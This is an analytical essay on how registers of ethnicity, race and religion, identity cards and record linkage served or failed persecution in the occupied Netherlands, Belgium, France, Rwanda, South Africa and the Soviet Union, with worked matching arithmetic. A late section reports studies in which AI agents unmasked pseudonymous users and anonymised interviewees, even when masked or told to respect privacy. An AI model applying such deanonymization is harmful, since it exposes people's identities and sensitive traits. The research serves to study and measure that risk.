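Comparing towns within one country removes many of these differences. Every Dutch municipality kept the same kind of population register and registered Jewish residents in 1941. Yet among the 122 municipalities with at least 25 "full Jews", survival ranged from under 10% to more than 75%.

Croes lists the survival rates that he and Tammes calculated for each town. In Enschede, 52% of 1,264 Jews survived, compared with 12% of 430 in Winschoten. In the neighbouring towns of Aalten and Winterswijk, near the German border, the rates were 59% and 19% respectively. Zeeland, where officials had started drawing up lists in June 1940, had the highest survival rate of any province, although few Jews lived there.

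Tammes regards this as the stronger refutation of the idea that registration helped the persecutors, and Croes concludes that near-complete registration cannot explain the low Dutch survival rate. Both conclusions go too far. The variation shows that registration was not sufficient, since thousands of registered people survived, including most of those in some towns. But registration was the same everywhere, so it could have raised the death rate in every town without causing the differences between them. If good addresses had doubled the number of arrests in every town, harsh towns and lenient ones would still have differed. The Germans also occupied all of these towns, and the unequal survival rates don't show that the occupation made no difference.

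A better test would need towns whose records differed in quality, and the Dutch registration had little such variation. Some municipalities sent their forms late or filled them in badly, but Lentz's inspectorate had made them correct the mistakes long before the deportations began.

Croes and Tammes used figures from 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jewish residents to find out what else affected survival. Survival was lower where more of the local policemen were pro-German and where people of different denominations rarely married each other. It was higher where there were more Catholics or more Jewish converts to Christianity, who had friends and relatives in both communities. Neither a pro-German mayor nor the local vote for the Dutch Nazi party made a significant difference. Survival was also lower where deportations started later, which Croes cannot readily explain.

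Croes and Tammes matched the town lists to the memorial book by date of birth and the first two letters of each name. One mistake in either source was enough to prevent a match, and they then counted the person as a survivor. The average survival rate they calculated was 29.6%, about 2.5 points above the accepted national figure. The error may be larger in places. In 2023 Paping found that 90% of the Jewish residents of five municipalities in Groningen had died, compared with 85% in earlier estimates, according to the University of Groningen's *More Jewish residents of five Groningen municipalities killed than previously estimated*. Errors of a few points are far too small to explain the gap between Aalten and Winterswijk.

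### Police, time and places to hide

Griffioen and Zeller have compared the Netherlands, Belgium and France in most detail, and EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* summarises their findings. One important factor they identify is the number of German police. Germany had about 4,700 policemen in the Netherlands and 1,800 in Belgium, although the two countries had similar populations. It had 7,400 in France, which covered a much larger area. Rauter had also reorganised the Dutch police so that they answered to him.

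Dutch regular police arrested about 26,000 Jews, almost 19% of the country's Jewish population. Belgian regular police helped arrest about 4,300, or 7%. Griffioen and Zeller conclude that local police involvement explains about a third of the difference between the two countries' death rates. The calculation assumes that the Germans would not have caught these people by other means, which is doubtful for anyone still living at a registered address.

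In both Belgium and the Netherlands, about half the people who received written call-up orders ignored them, even though the authorities had complete registers. In Belgium, German police then carried out violent round-ups in Antwerp and Brussels in August and September 1942, and most of the remaining Jews went into hiding. Many were immigrants from eastern Europe who had their own organisations. From October, the Germans also drafted Belgians to work in Germany, which gave non-Jews a reason to build hiding networks. In the Netherlands, similar networks appeared only about eight months later, when most of the Dutch victims were already dead.

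The German police in the Netherlands relied more on deception. They had sent Jewish men to labour camps early in 1942, and that October they emptied the camps and rounded up the men's families, more than 12,000 people in all. They later cleared hospitals, orphanages and homes for the elderly. They also handed out temporary exemptions from deportation, which covered 46,000 people at their peak in December 1942. People with an exemption tended to stay at home, and the police collected them from their legal addresses once it lapsed. The deception made the register more useful, since the police could use it to find people only if they stayed at their listed addresses.

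Croes doubts that exemptions mattered much outside Amsterdam, where officials issued most of them. Croes also objects to the idea that victims were passive and had nowhere to hide, because at least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding, many as soon as the deportations began. Croes considers the hunt for these people more important. In Amsterdam the Henneicke Column, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis, caught about 8,370 Jews. Its members received 7.5 guilders for each person and later 40, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014). Relative to the number of Jews in each district, the Amsterdam security police caught ten times as many people in hiding as the Maastricht office.

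By Croes's estimates, the hunters in the Netherlands caught at least 12,000 people in hiding, about 43% of those who hid, while 16,100 survived. In Belgium, hunters caught at most 8,240 out of some 30,000, or 27%. The hunters in the Netherlands were clearly more effective, but this can explain only a small part of the gap between the two countries' death rates, which is more than 30 percentage points. If the Dutch rate of capture had been as low as Belgium's, a little over 4,000 more people would have lived, about 3% of the Jewish population in the Netherlands. Croes's number of arrests is a minimum, but even 20,000 arrests would raise that share to only about 7%.

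Most of the gap arose earlier. Close to half of Belgium's Jews went into hiding, but only about a fifth of those in the Netherlands did, so a much larger share of Jews in the Netherlands stayed at their registered addresses. The register may therefore have had a larger effect than Croes allows. These figures do not show how large it was, since people also stayed home because they lacked money, worried about their families, or trusted an exemption.

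### Antwerp, Brussels and Paris

Death rates also varied within Belgium. In Antwerp 65% of the Jews died, compared with 37% in Brussels, 42% in Charleroi and 35% in Liège. The historian Lieven Saerens, whose figures Tammes reports, attributes Antwerp's higher rate partly to better records. Antwerp had registered Jewish foreigners earlier than other cities, and in June 1942 its officials tracked more accurately who collected the compulsory yellow star. This is among the best evidence that the quality of registration changed death rates, because the four cities were in the same country under the same occupation government.

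The comparison between Antwerp and Brussels is not conclusive, because the Antwerp police were also less reluctant than the Brussels police to help seize Jews. Most of the arrests involving regular Belgian police took place in Antwerp. A city government that hires forty clerks to keep a file of Jews up to date may well have police who are willing to use it.

France had no recent figures on its Jewish population before the war, since its last census to ask about religion dated from 1872. The German military administration ordered a registration of Jews in September 1940, and the police stations of Paris and its suburbs carried it out between 3 and 19 October, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *French Police Report Concerning the Identification of the Jews* (1940). The French government also ordered a census of Jews in the unoccupied zone. JTA's *Census of All Jews Ordered* lists the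 penalties for failing to register as prison, a fine or a concentration camp. Xavier Vallat, who ran the government's agency for Jewish affairs, suspected that about a tenth of France's Jews had not registered.

The quality of the French files was uneven. The form asked only married people for their address, and provincial records often lacked a person's sex, occupation or nationality, but in Paris a police department constantly updated the card index. In mid-July 1942, French police used lists of names and addresses from these files to arrest almost 13,000 Jews in the Paris region, including children who were French citizens. According to EHRI, about 30,000 French policemen were available in the region for such operations, roughly four times the number of German police in the whole country.

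In early September, after protests from church leaders and pressure from the United States, the French government stopped large-scale arrests. The Germans had thirty trains ready for October and could not fill any of them. The card index had not changed in those two months. It had been very effective while the French police were willing to act on it, but the German police were too few to replace them.

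In France, too, the SS found victims without lists of names. They had none for the zone that Italy had occupied, so they seized men on the street and deported those who were circumcised. The method was crude and slow, and it missed women unless the searchers could identify them some other way.

Studies that follow individuals can show at which stage of this process their fates diverged. Mercklé and Zalc reconstructed what happened to 992 Jews from the northern French town of Lens. The authorities arrested 491 of them and deported 468, of whom 449 died, so more than 90% of those arrested died. A register can affect only whether and when the police find a person, so a study of registration should measure arrests or deportations as well as deaths. *Associating Locality-Level Characteristics With Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2019) does this for Dutch municipalities, analysing the odds of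 deportation separately from the risk of death afterwards.

### Registered refugees in Amsterdam

If Seltzer and Anderson are right, refugees in the Netherlands died less often than Dutch Jews because the refugees avoided registration.

*Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017) traces 76,916 Jews on a registration list that Amsterdam completed around May 1941, about 75% of whom died. It compares people born abroad with people born in the Netherlands, holding age, sex, nationality, religion, marriage and social class constant. The odds of survival were 1.59 times as high for those born abroad. For the study's reference group, young Dutch women and girls without a job, this would raise the chance of survival from 24% to 34%.

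Everyone in the study was on the list, so avoiding registration cannot explain this advantage. Tammes suggests that immigrants understood the Nazis' intentions better and were quicker to hide or flee. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because foreign names are easier to misspell and a failed match again counts as survival. Tammes used only the first two letters of each name to limit this problem. The list excludes unregistered refugees, so the study cannot show how they fared. They may have survived at an even higher rate, but Seltzer and Anderson's comparison does not establish this.

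The advantage was not universal either. Croes found no difference nationally between Jews of German and Dutch nationality, and in Paris and Antwerp immigrants were more likely than native Jews to be deported. French policy explains much of this, because the government agreed in July 1942 to hand over foreign and stateless Jews first.

Social ties made a larger difference than birthplace in Amsterdam. For otherwise similar people, the estimated chance of survival was 49% for Jews who had left the congregations and 63% for those in mixed marriages, who were officially exempt from deportation. The registration had identified the first group through their grandparents, as the Germans intended, but many had non-Jewish friends who could hide them.

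### The German census of 1939

Historians also disagree about whether the persecutors used the records of Germany's May 1939 census at all, though they are among the best known. It was the first German census to classify people by the Nuremberg Laws, which defined Jews by their grandparents instead of their own religion. JTA's *First Racial Census Puts Reich Jews at 0.42% of Population* reports that the census counted 330,892 Jews, including those in annexed Austria and the Sudetenland.

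In *The Nazi Census*, Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth call this census the cornerstone of the registration of Jews in Austria and suspect that officials used it to draw up lists for the transports of early 1941. Jutta Wietog, who studied Nazi-era censuses, found no proof that the returns were used this way. Gerhard Exner and Peter Schimany also doubt it. Their reasons, as relayed by Tammes, are that the addresses were out of date and nobody had yet transferred them to a card system.

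Exner and Schimany accept that census tables helped officials plan and organise the transports. On their account, the census supplied aggregate data, and the names and current addresses must have come from elsewhere. Their second objection is the stronger one, because clerks could have copied the addresses onto cards if ordered to, but the copies would not have shown where people had moved in the two years since the count.

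## Recording ethnicity, race and religion

The German and Dutch authorities both reduced a person's family history to a single entry recording the person's group. Such an entry stays the same when the person marries into another group, changes religion or moves to a town where nobody knows the family. Clerks usually assign it in infancy by copying it from the parents. If it also appears on an identity card, strangers can read it.

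Records of ethnicity, race or religion help persecutors more when the people searching don't know their victims. Neighbours in Kavala already knew who was Jewish, but a stranger at a checkpoint would have needed a list. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers included both neighbours and strangers.

### Rwanda's identity booklets

Rwandans used the names Hutu, Tutsi and Twa before Belgium ruled the country, but people could move between the groups. Piton (2019), in *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace ?*, a history of Rwanda's identity cards, quotes a telegram from as late as 1987 in which a local intelligence office explained that Tutsi who became poor had become Hutu, Hutu who grew rich had become Tutsi, and the two groups had often intermarried.

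Belgian officials regarded the groups as separate races. In the mid-1920s they considered making Africans in Rwanda and Burundi wear metal identification bracelets, backed by an enormous fingerprint register, but settled for identity booklets like those in the Belgian Congo. From 1930, clerks entered Hutu, Tutsi or Twa under "tribe" in the booklet's section on the holder's origin. The Belgians changed that heading to "race" in 1944. The Rwandan commemoration site Kwibuka dates the cards to 1932 instead.

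Seltzer and Anderson write that the Belgians used registration to make these loose categories rigid, mainly to support a policy that favoured Tutsi. Piton is more cautious about motive, since the booklets recorded many other things and were part of a general effort to tax and police the population. Rwanda's king, Mutara Rudahigwa, complained in 1957 that the ethnic entry depended entirely on what people declared. He wrote that many Hutu declared themselves Tutsi, and that many impoverished Tutsi no longer dared to.

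Rwanda became independent in 1962 under Hutu leaders, who kept the ethnic entry on identity cards. From 1981 everyone over 16 had to carry a card with their ethnic group printed below the photograph. The local authority, called a commune, held a matching sheet on each person. Anyone who moved had to report to both the old and new communes and exchange their card.

The birth registers show how ethnicity became a more fixed category. The Kinyarwanda word *ubwoko* had meant a person's clan, and clerks in the commune of Karago were still recording the clans of newborn children in 1972–73. In the register for 1976–78, someone had crossed out the printed column heading "family" and written "ethnicity" in pen, and clerks entered Hutu, Tutsi or Twa in that column. By the 1980s the printed forms had separate columns for the ethnicity of the child, the father and the mother. A child of married parents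 took the father's ethnicity.

According to Seltzer and Anderson, commune officials sent the prefecture and the capital monthly population figures for each local area, broken down by ethnicity. They also sent monthly lists of the individuals who had been born, died, married or moved, and a yearly list of the whole population. The government therefore had recent mesodata (local totals) and microdata (individual records) on the same group.

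In peacetime, Rwanda used its records of ethnicity to enforce quotas that limited the share of Tutsi in secondary schools and public jobs. The quotas gave Tutsi a reason to change their recorded ethnicity and officials a reason to stop them. When the recorded Tutsi share of the population fell from 11.05% in 1979 to 10.94% in 1980, the interior ministry blamed falsified declarations and marriages between Hutu men and Tutsi women. In 1987 a prefect received orders to seize the papers of a senior civil servant and everyone else descended from his grandfather, and to issue new ones that said Tutsi. Officials had registered his family as Hutu around 1950 because it owned no cattle.

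Local officials policed the entry too. After war broke out in 1990, a man named Jovithe Ryaka lost his card and applied for a new one. The clerk, who played football with him, wrote "Hutu" on it and told him it would be useful one day. The mayor, Octavien Ngenzi, noticed, fined the clerk 500 francs and made out another card that said "Tutsi". In 2018, Ryaka told this story to a Paris appeal court, which upheld Ngenzi's life sentence for his part in the genocide.

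### Three attempts to drop the entry

In June 1956 Rwanda's High Council, an advisory body to the king, asked the Belgians to remove the words Hutu, Tutsi and Twa from official documents. The senior Belgian official in the country supported the request, but his superiors did nothing. The king suggested recording occupations instead, and the council tried again in 1958.

Hutu politicians opposed removing ethnicity from Rwandan identity cards. Their Bahutu Manifesto of 1957, which had nine signatories, argued that removal would only conceal favouritism towards Tutsi and make it impossible to prove with statistics. Belgian officials who wanted the category for their surveys were also reluctant to lose it. The signatories' concern had some basis, since a small Tutsi elite held most of the chiefs' posts. Seltzer and Anderson report that advocates for some vulnerable groups in Britain and the United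 States have also been among the strongest supporters of collecting such data, which help to show discrimination. In Rwanda, however, a survey of chiefs and schoolchildren would have shown whether Tutsi were favoured, without recording ethnicity on every adult's identity card.

President Juvénal Habyarimana made the last attempt to remove the ethnicity entry from identity cards. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. Habyarimana said on 18 October that removing the entry was not a priority, but on 13 November he announced that he would do it. He presented the new card mainly as a security measure, saying that the enemy had found the old one easy to forge. The extremist newspaper *Kangura* campaigned against the plan for years and claimed that 85% of Tutsi had already changed their ethnicity on paper. The authorities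 had not distributed the new cards when the genocide began in April 1994.

### Roadblocks and neighbours

The killers murdered between 800,000 and a million people in about three months. Soldiers, militiamen and local residents set up roadblocks on main roads and dirt tracks, often only a few hundred metres apart, and demanded identity cards from everyone who passed. At a church in Gikondo, a district of the capital, Kigali, gendarmes took the adults' cards and compared them with a list of names. Militiamen then attacked with machetes and clubs. Brent Beardsley, a United Nations officer, heard this from two military observers and a priest whom the gendarmes had forced to watch.

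The best evidence that the card itself mattered comes from Tutsi who carried a Hutu one. A woman who had obtained hers in 1979 told the international tribunal for Rwanda that killers took her to the edge of a pit four times and let her go each time she showed it. A hotel worker in Butare survived because of a clerk's slip. The clerk had struck out "Hutu" but had also put a faint line through "Tutsi", which the man had darkened. This evidence is one-sided, because most people whose false cards did not convince the guards did not survive to testify.

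The hotel worker thought the trick had worked only because he came from elsewhere and nobody in Butare knew him. In the countryside, killers and victims had often lived on the same hill all their lives. Piton, drawing partly on the historian Hélène Dumas, describes killers who relied on this local knowledge to identify people when they did not trust the papers. One guard in Kigali said on the radio that when a refugee had no card, he asked the older people in the group whether they knew the person.

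A Hutu identity card gave no lasting protection if people looked into the holder's origins. Piton retells the case of Claudette, a young woman whose family had Hutu papers and who had faced little discrimination. When rumours about the family started in April 1994, a delegation travelled to her father's home region to check. People there had known her grandfather as a Tutsi. The killers murdered her grandfather and father, but Claudette survived in a convent.

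Tharcisse Renzaho, the prefect of Kigali, said on the radio on 18 June that removing the ethnic entries from identity cards would be pointless, because officials could consult the population registers and Rwandans knew their neighbours well enough anyway. He admitted that checking might be harder in areas that the RPF had captured, since the registers there had been torn up. Renzaho was helping to organise the roadblocks, so he knew how they worked, but he also had a political reason to reject the idea.

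Replacing the cards in 1990 would therefore have done little for a family in the village where it had always lived. It could have helped people whom the guards did not know, such as those fleeing along the roads or living in Kigali. The communal registers would still have listed them, but a guard would have had to send someone to check, often in another commune. Nobody knows how many people this would have saved. Seltzer and Anderson noted in 2001 that the role of the register had "yet to be spelled out in detail", and Piton wrote in 2019 that most of the history of the cards remained to be written.

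The guards also made many mistakes. In some communes around Kigali, officials had written "RP" on valid cards, for *registre de la population*. Some guards took this for "RPF" and killed the holders. Guards killed or threatened Hutu with Hutu cards for having the light skin or narrow noses that Rwandans associated with Tutsi. A radio broadcaster asked guards to check such cases with the mayor or a local councillor, so that Hutu would not exterminate one another. Ramapo College suggests, in its introduction to an online exhibit about the cards, that official categories lead people to expect sharp divisions between groups and to react violently when someone does not fit.

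### Race classification in South Africa

South Africa's *Population Registration Act, 1950*, in force until 1991, required officials to classify and register every inhabitant by race. A person's classification determined where they could live, which schools their children could attend and whom they could marry.

Many people did not fit their official racial group, because they looked different from the rest of it or lived with people of another race. In the early 1950s officials classified people by "community acceptance", meaning the race that others took them to be. By the late 1960s they relied on descent, which they established from paperwork. *The Book of Life* (2014), an article on the register, traces this change.

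Officials could change a person's recorded race and later change it back. In 1966 South African officials reclassified Sandra Laing, a ten-year-old with two white parents, as Coloured because of her appearance. They reclassified her as white in 1967, after parliament had changed the law to give descent more weight. Parliament also amended the act in 1973 and backdated some of the changes to 1953 and 1956.

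Officials used the returns of the 1951 census to assign a race to six million people for the first time and to issue green identity cards. *The Book of Life* judges that this worked "with surprising success". In the 1970s, according to the South African website SLiPNet, the state classified many children at birth from their parents' answers to the 1951 census, without the families noticing.

The second version of the register was much less successful. After 1970 the government tried to replace the green cards with a 50-page booklet called the Book of Life, which was meant to cover every stage of its holder's life. The government never managed to re-register even the people who already had green cards.

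### The pass bureau

Black South Africans, whom the state called Natives and later Bantu, had to carry a different document. A 1952 law introduced the reference book, which combined permission to live and work in a town with tax receipts and employers' names. People called it the *dompas*, the stupid pass. A single office in Pretoria, the Central Reference Bureau, was supposed to keep an up-to-date copy of every book and confirm each holder's identity by fingerprints. *From Hubris to Chaos* (Breckenridge, 2002) calls the system "a complete failure" in nearly every respect.

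The reasons included the number of fingerprints to be processed. In June 1952 one of the planners noted that an expert could reliably process no more than 30 sets a day, and calculated that the bureau would need 66 experts just to keep up with the number of people turning 16. He did not mention the 2.5 million men who would be getting books as adults. At the same rate, their prints would take one expert about 83,000 days, and about as many women would follow.

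Records of tax payments and address changes were at least a month behind by May 1954, and the bureau never caught up. By July about 80,000 registration cards were arriving every month. The staff also had to look up tax details for 17,000 court writs in three weeks, and to check about 3,000 requests a month for replacement books against the original applications. By February 1955 the registration teams had reached 1.3 million men, roughly half the total, and were slowing down as they moved into the countryside.

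The police enforced the pass system by stopping black people on the street and asking for the book, and anyone who could not produce a valid one was liable to arrest. The system therefore did not depend on finding particular people at home, for which the bureau would have been little use. The bureau's chief clerk was pleased that an officer could "simply" look through the book and no longer had to ask a series of questions. In practice, people had to keep their own records in order and bore the consequences when they did not.

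The books also raised money. Workers had to pay their tax arrears before they could get one, and in the districts where teams had issued them the government collected £300,000 more between March and October 1953 than a year earlier. Workers also lost a form of protection, because the new book had no place for the terms of a contract. The old system had included written contracts, and the Durban office alone was handling 200 to 300 complaints a month from workers who said their employers had broken them. When the Durban office objected to leaving out the terms, officials in Pretoria replied that it saved labour.

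Breckenridge (2014), in *Biometric State*, reproduces photographs by Ernest Cole with captions describing how people applying for passes queued from half past five in the morning and might not get in if they came late. Breckenridge argues that most of the authoritarian effects of central fingerprinting will survive computerisation unless governments pay attention to them. This is plausible for the pass system, since computers could have cleared the bureau's backlog but would not have changed the duty to carry a book or the arrests.

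### Nationality in Soviet passports

The Soviet Union introduced internal passports in 1932, with an entry for nationality, meaning ethnic origin. At first, people could largely choose what to put. In 1938 the political police ordered officials to take the entry from the parents' documents instead, so that someone of German or Polish descent could no longer register as Russian by declaring it. In later decades, children of mixed marriages could choose only between their parents' nationalities when they turned 16.

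Stalin's government deported entire nationalities, including the Koreans of the Soviet Far East in 1937, the Volga Germans in 1941 and the Chechens in 1944. Passports cannot have been the only way to find these people, because most collective farmers had none until the 1970s. By 1937 other sources of names had replaced the census, and passport records may have been among them. After the war, the nationality entry in passports was mostly used for quieter discrimination, such as keeping Jews out of certain universities and jobs. Russia removed the entry in 1997.

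### Records without a group field

Governments can leave ethnicity, race and religion out of their registries, as the Netherlands has done with religion since the Second World War, and some countries forbid officials to collect such information at all. A persecutor then has no ready-made list. The wartime occupiers of Norway had to make people fill in forms, which took time and gave some a warning.

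A registry with no field for ethnicity, race or religion can still reveal them. Many Tamil and Sinhalese surnames are easy to tell apart, so a Sri Lankan reading a list of names and addresses can pick out most of the Tamil households. This is probably how the anti-Tamil rioters of July 1983 used voting and tax records. Birthplace, first language, a parent's name or the school someone attended can also reveal which group that person belongs to.

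A government also cannot know in advance which fields will be dangerous. Seltzer and Anderson point out that persecutors have usually chosen their targets by race, religion, birthplace or language, but have sometimes targeted much broader groups, such as city dwellers, people with advanced education or everyone who could read. In those cases the dangerous entry would be an address or a school certificate, which few people would think to leave out.

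Guessing from names produces errors, and false matches make up a larger share of the results when the group is small. Suppose a country has a million inhabitants, and a search by name finds 80% of the people in a group but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If the group has 100,000 members, the search produces 80,000 correct names and 45,000 false matches. If it has only 10,000 members, the search produces 8,000 correct names and 49,500 false matches, so about six out of seven people on the list are not members.

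A mob that wants to burn down shops may not care whether it has identified the owners' ethnicity or religion correctly. An administration that issues exemptions and hears appeals, as the German one did in the Netherlands, needs better evidence and has to pay people to collect it. Leaving ethnicity, race or religion out of a registry therefore protects a small group with ordinary names quite well against an orderly bureaucracy, but it hardly protects a large group with distinctive names against a crowd. It also doesn't change what neighbours know about each other. Rwanda removed ethnicity from its identity cards after the genocide, but *Constructing identity through commemoration*, which draws on interviews and visits to memorial events, finds that a public "survivor identity" rooted in the old categories has developed around these events.

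### What AI can infer about people

Careful investigators have always been able to work out things that a file does not contain. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make this much easier. Since 2024, researchers have shown that these models can infer where someone lives, what job they have and roughly what they earn from ordinary online comments. In 2026, two research teams measured how often models can also name the person.

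*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to the agent, which could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and declined to answer in most of the rest. Each profile cost $1 to $4, so a search for 100,000 people would cost $100,000 to $400,000 at that rate.

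The people in this test were easier to find than most because they had published their real names themselves, so they had probably made little effort to hide. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent named between 25% and 52%, and between 72% and 90% of those names were right. The researchers also tried it on real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names, in which scientists talked to an AI interviewer about their work. It appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists and got two wrong, though nobody could fully confirm the matches.

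*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) addressed the lack of confirmed answers by using interviews whose subjects were known. A model wrote 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The best five of the 15 set-ups tested identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use. Some open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the subjects without web search, from their training alone.

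The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. For six set-ups, only 18% to 45% of all the names the models proposed were correct, but 89% to 97% of those marked high-confidence were. Someone using such a system could discard the doubtful answers and keep a short list with few false matches.

Real interviews gave a much lower rate. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 that Anthropic had released and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true rate may be higher, since they could count only matches they could verify. The gap is probably mostly because someone who has invited questions from strangers on Reddit and linked to a personal website is much easier to find than an ordinary office worker.

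The usual precautions helped less than one might expect. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had identified. At least one model still named the subject in 85% of them. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Instructing the models to respect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search, so an operator with access to the search history could still see it.

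Both teams measured whether a model could name someone, not whether it could tell their ethnicity or religion. A state with a population register already knows everyone's name, but it lacks these traits if the register has no field for them. The experiments are indirectly relevant because people discuss their faith, sexuality or politics under pseudonyms to keep them separate from their names. Once a model has linked a pseudonym to a name, an official can add the trait to the register entry. Lermen and colleagues stress that the models pick up the same clues as a skilled investigator at a far lower cost, so people who were safe because nobody would spend a day investigating them are less safe now.

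Web searches are still a poor substitute for a group field when a state wants to find a whole population. A field in a register covers babies, old people and others who have never written anything online, while the searches work only for people who have left traces there. Even a 67% success rate among Hacker News users would identify only a small share of any ethnic group. Leaving out the field protects people even less when the state can search its own text instead of the public web. Benefit applications, school reports, asylum interviews and medical notes cover many people who never post anything, and they often mention a language, a place of worship or a family's origins in passing. Those remarks were safe in a paper archive because no office had the staff to read every page.

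## Joining and searching separate files

Keeping records in separate offices once protected people in a similar way. A government might hold someone's tax return, hospital notes and court record, but in different buildings, on different forms and under different reference numbers. An official who wanted all three had to write to three offices, and at each one a clerk had to find the file and decide whether it belonged to the right person. Finding everyone with a certain trait was much harder. If a card index was ordered by surname, a clerk looking for everyone born in a particular town would have had to go through every card. Even East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept about 5,700 separate card indexes, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives*, and the surviving cards stretch for about 12 kilometres.

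American lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity", a phrase known from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A television correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for its summary of the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had alleged links to organised crime. They argued that he had almost no privacy to lose because arrests and convictions are public. The justices saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". They added that the government would hardly have paid to compile the summaries if the facts had been easy to get.

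The ruling kept the summary from the public but left it with the FBI, which held such summaries on more than 24 million people. Some included information about other people with similar names.

### Punched cards

Herman Hollerith's punched-card machines made it much faster to search and count records that clerks had already transferred to cards. In 1888 the United States census office held a contest to process old returns from four areas of St Louis. According to the Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine*, Hollerith transferred the data in 72.5 hours, modestly faster than the next-best time of 100.5. He then prepared the data for tabulation in 5.5 hours, about eight times as fast as the next-best time of 44.5.

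Punching cards remained much slower than running them through the machine. According to the Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census*, a clerk could punch about 500 cards a day, while an average operator could run about 7,000. At those rates, punching cards for ten million people would take one clerk 20,000 working days, and each later run would take one operator about 1,400. The sorter could also respond to combinations of holes, such as those for married farmers over 40.

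Whether punched cards helped the Nazis find individual victims is disputed. An article in the statistics magazine *Significance* says the regime used IBM's cards to track everything in its territory, starting with the 1933 census. *Locating the victims* (Kistermann, 1997) argues that the authorities did not use the census results to find victims. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum says they relied on paper records and local knowledge, which fits the Dutch case. It adds that from 1942 the headquarters of the concentration camp system did use punched-card machines to manage living prisoners, for example to find tailors for war production.

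### Matching records with and without a shared number

Record linkage is simple when two files contain the same reliable identity number. A computer looks up each number from one file in the other, and most mistakes come from typing errors, missing numbers and false papers. Without a shared number, the computer has to compare details such as names, dates of birth and addresses, any of which may be wrong or out of date.

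The usual method dates from 1969, when Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised earlier work by Howard Newcombe and colleagues, as *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) recounts. It gives each detail a weight that depends on two probabilities:

- *m* is the probability that the detail agrees when both records describe the same person.
- *u* is the probability that it agrees when they describe different people.

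If the detail agrees, its weight is log2(m/u). If it disagrees, the weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), as set out in *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages with Markov chain based Monte Carlo* (2019). A weight of 1 doubles the odds that the records match, and a weight of −1 halves them.

A date of birth might agree in 98% of true matches and in one in 10,000 pairs of different people. Agreement then has a weight of log2(0.98/0.0001), or about 13.3, and disagreement has a weight of about −5.6. Sex is much less useful. Even if it also agrees in 98% of true matches, agreement adds only about 1, because half of all pairs of different people agree by chance.

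Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free linkage software from Britain's Ministry of Justice, adds up the weights for one pair of records:

| Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting odds, before any comparison | −6.67 |
| First name | +4.74 |
| Surname | +6.49 |
| Date of birth | −1.97 |
| City | −1.12 |
| Email address | +8.00 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 9.48 |

The probability of a match is 2^9.48 / (1 + 2^9.48), or about 99.9%. The names and email address easily outweigh the details that count against a match.

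The result depends heavily on the starting odds, so evidence that is almost conclusive in a small, overlapping pair of files can be very weak in a national register. A starting weight of −6.67 means that about one pair in a hundred is a true match before any comparison. If an official instead compares one person's record with a register of ten million people, in which that person appears once, the starting weight is about −23.3. The same five comparisons then bring the total to about −7.1, which is a 0.7% probability of a match.

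Adding the weights also assumes that the details are independent of one another, which is often false. People from the same community may share first names, surnames and a neighbourhood. If the software uses national averages for *u*, it will give these shared details too much weight and produce more false matches within that community. Good systems adjust for common names, but this requires good data on the group.

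Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. The computer links pairs of records that score above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and clerks review those in between. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) notes that their rule sends clerks as few pairs as possible for given error rates. Ordinary administrative software works the same way. The IWeb Administrator Guide's *Probabilistic Rules/Logic*, on the Arizona health department's website, describes the result as match, non-match or unsure.

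The Ministry of Justice uses Splink software to link records across court, prison and probation systems, which have no common number. The ministry's *Splink Master Record* lists files containing about 66 million records before duplicates are removed, including 38.6 million from the family and civil courts. Analysts once waited up to a year for linked data and now get it weekly. In an Essex pilot, the software finds the police numbers of people on probation, and the ministry sends those numbers to the police every day to check for new arrests. Another pilot aims to use linkage to give each person a single identifier across the criminal justice systems, which would supply the common number they lack.

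None of this needs a language model. The ministry usually lets the software match records automatically, though in some uses a person chooses from a list of possible matches. The ministry acknowledges that linkage may be less accurate for some groups, and that even its human reviewers cannot be certain which pairs are true matches.

### Why large searches flag the wrong people

When a government searches for a small group, false matches can outnumber correct ones, both in a search by surname and in a much more accurate one. Suppose a government searches records on 200 million people for 200,000 of them, and the search finds 95% of those people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly identify 190,000 people and wrongly flag about 2 million.

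| | People in the records | People flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 200,000 | 190,000 |
| Everyone else | 199,800,000 | 1,998,000 |
| Total | 200,000,000 | 2,188,000 |

Only 190,000 of the 2,188,000 people flagged are targets, or about 9%. Raising the share of targets found from 95% to 100% would barely change this. The government would have to cut the share of non-targets it flags to about 0.1% for half of the people flagged to be targets, and to about 0.01% for 90% of them to be targets.

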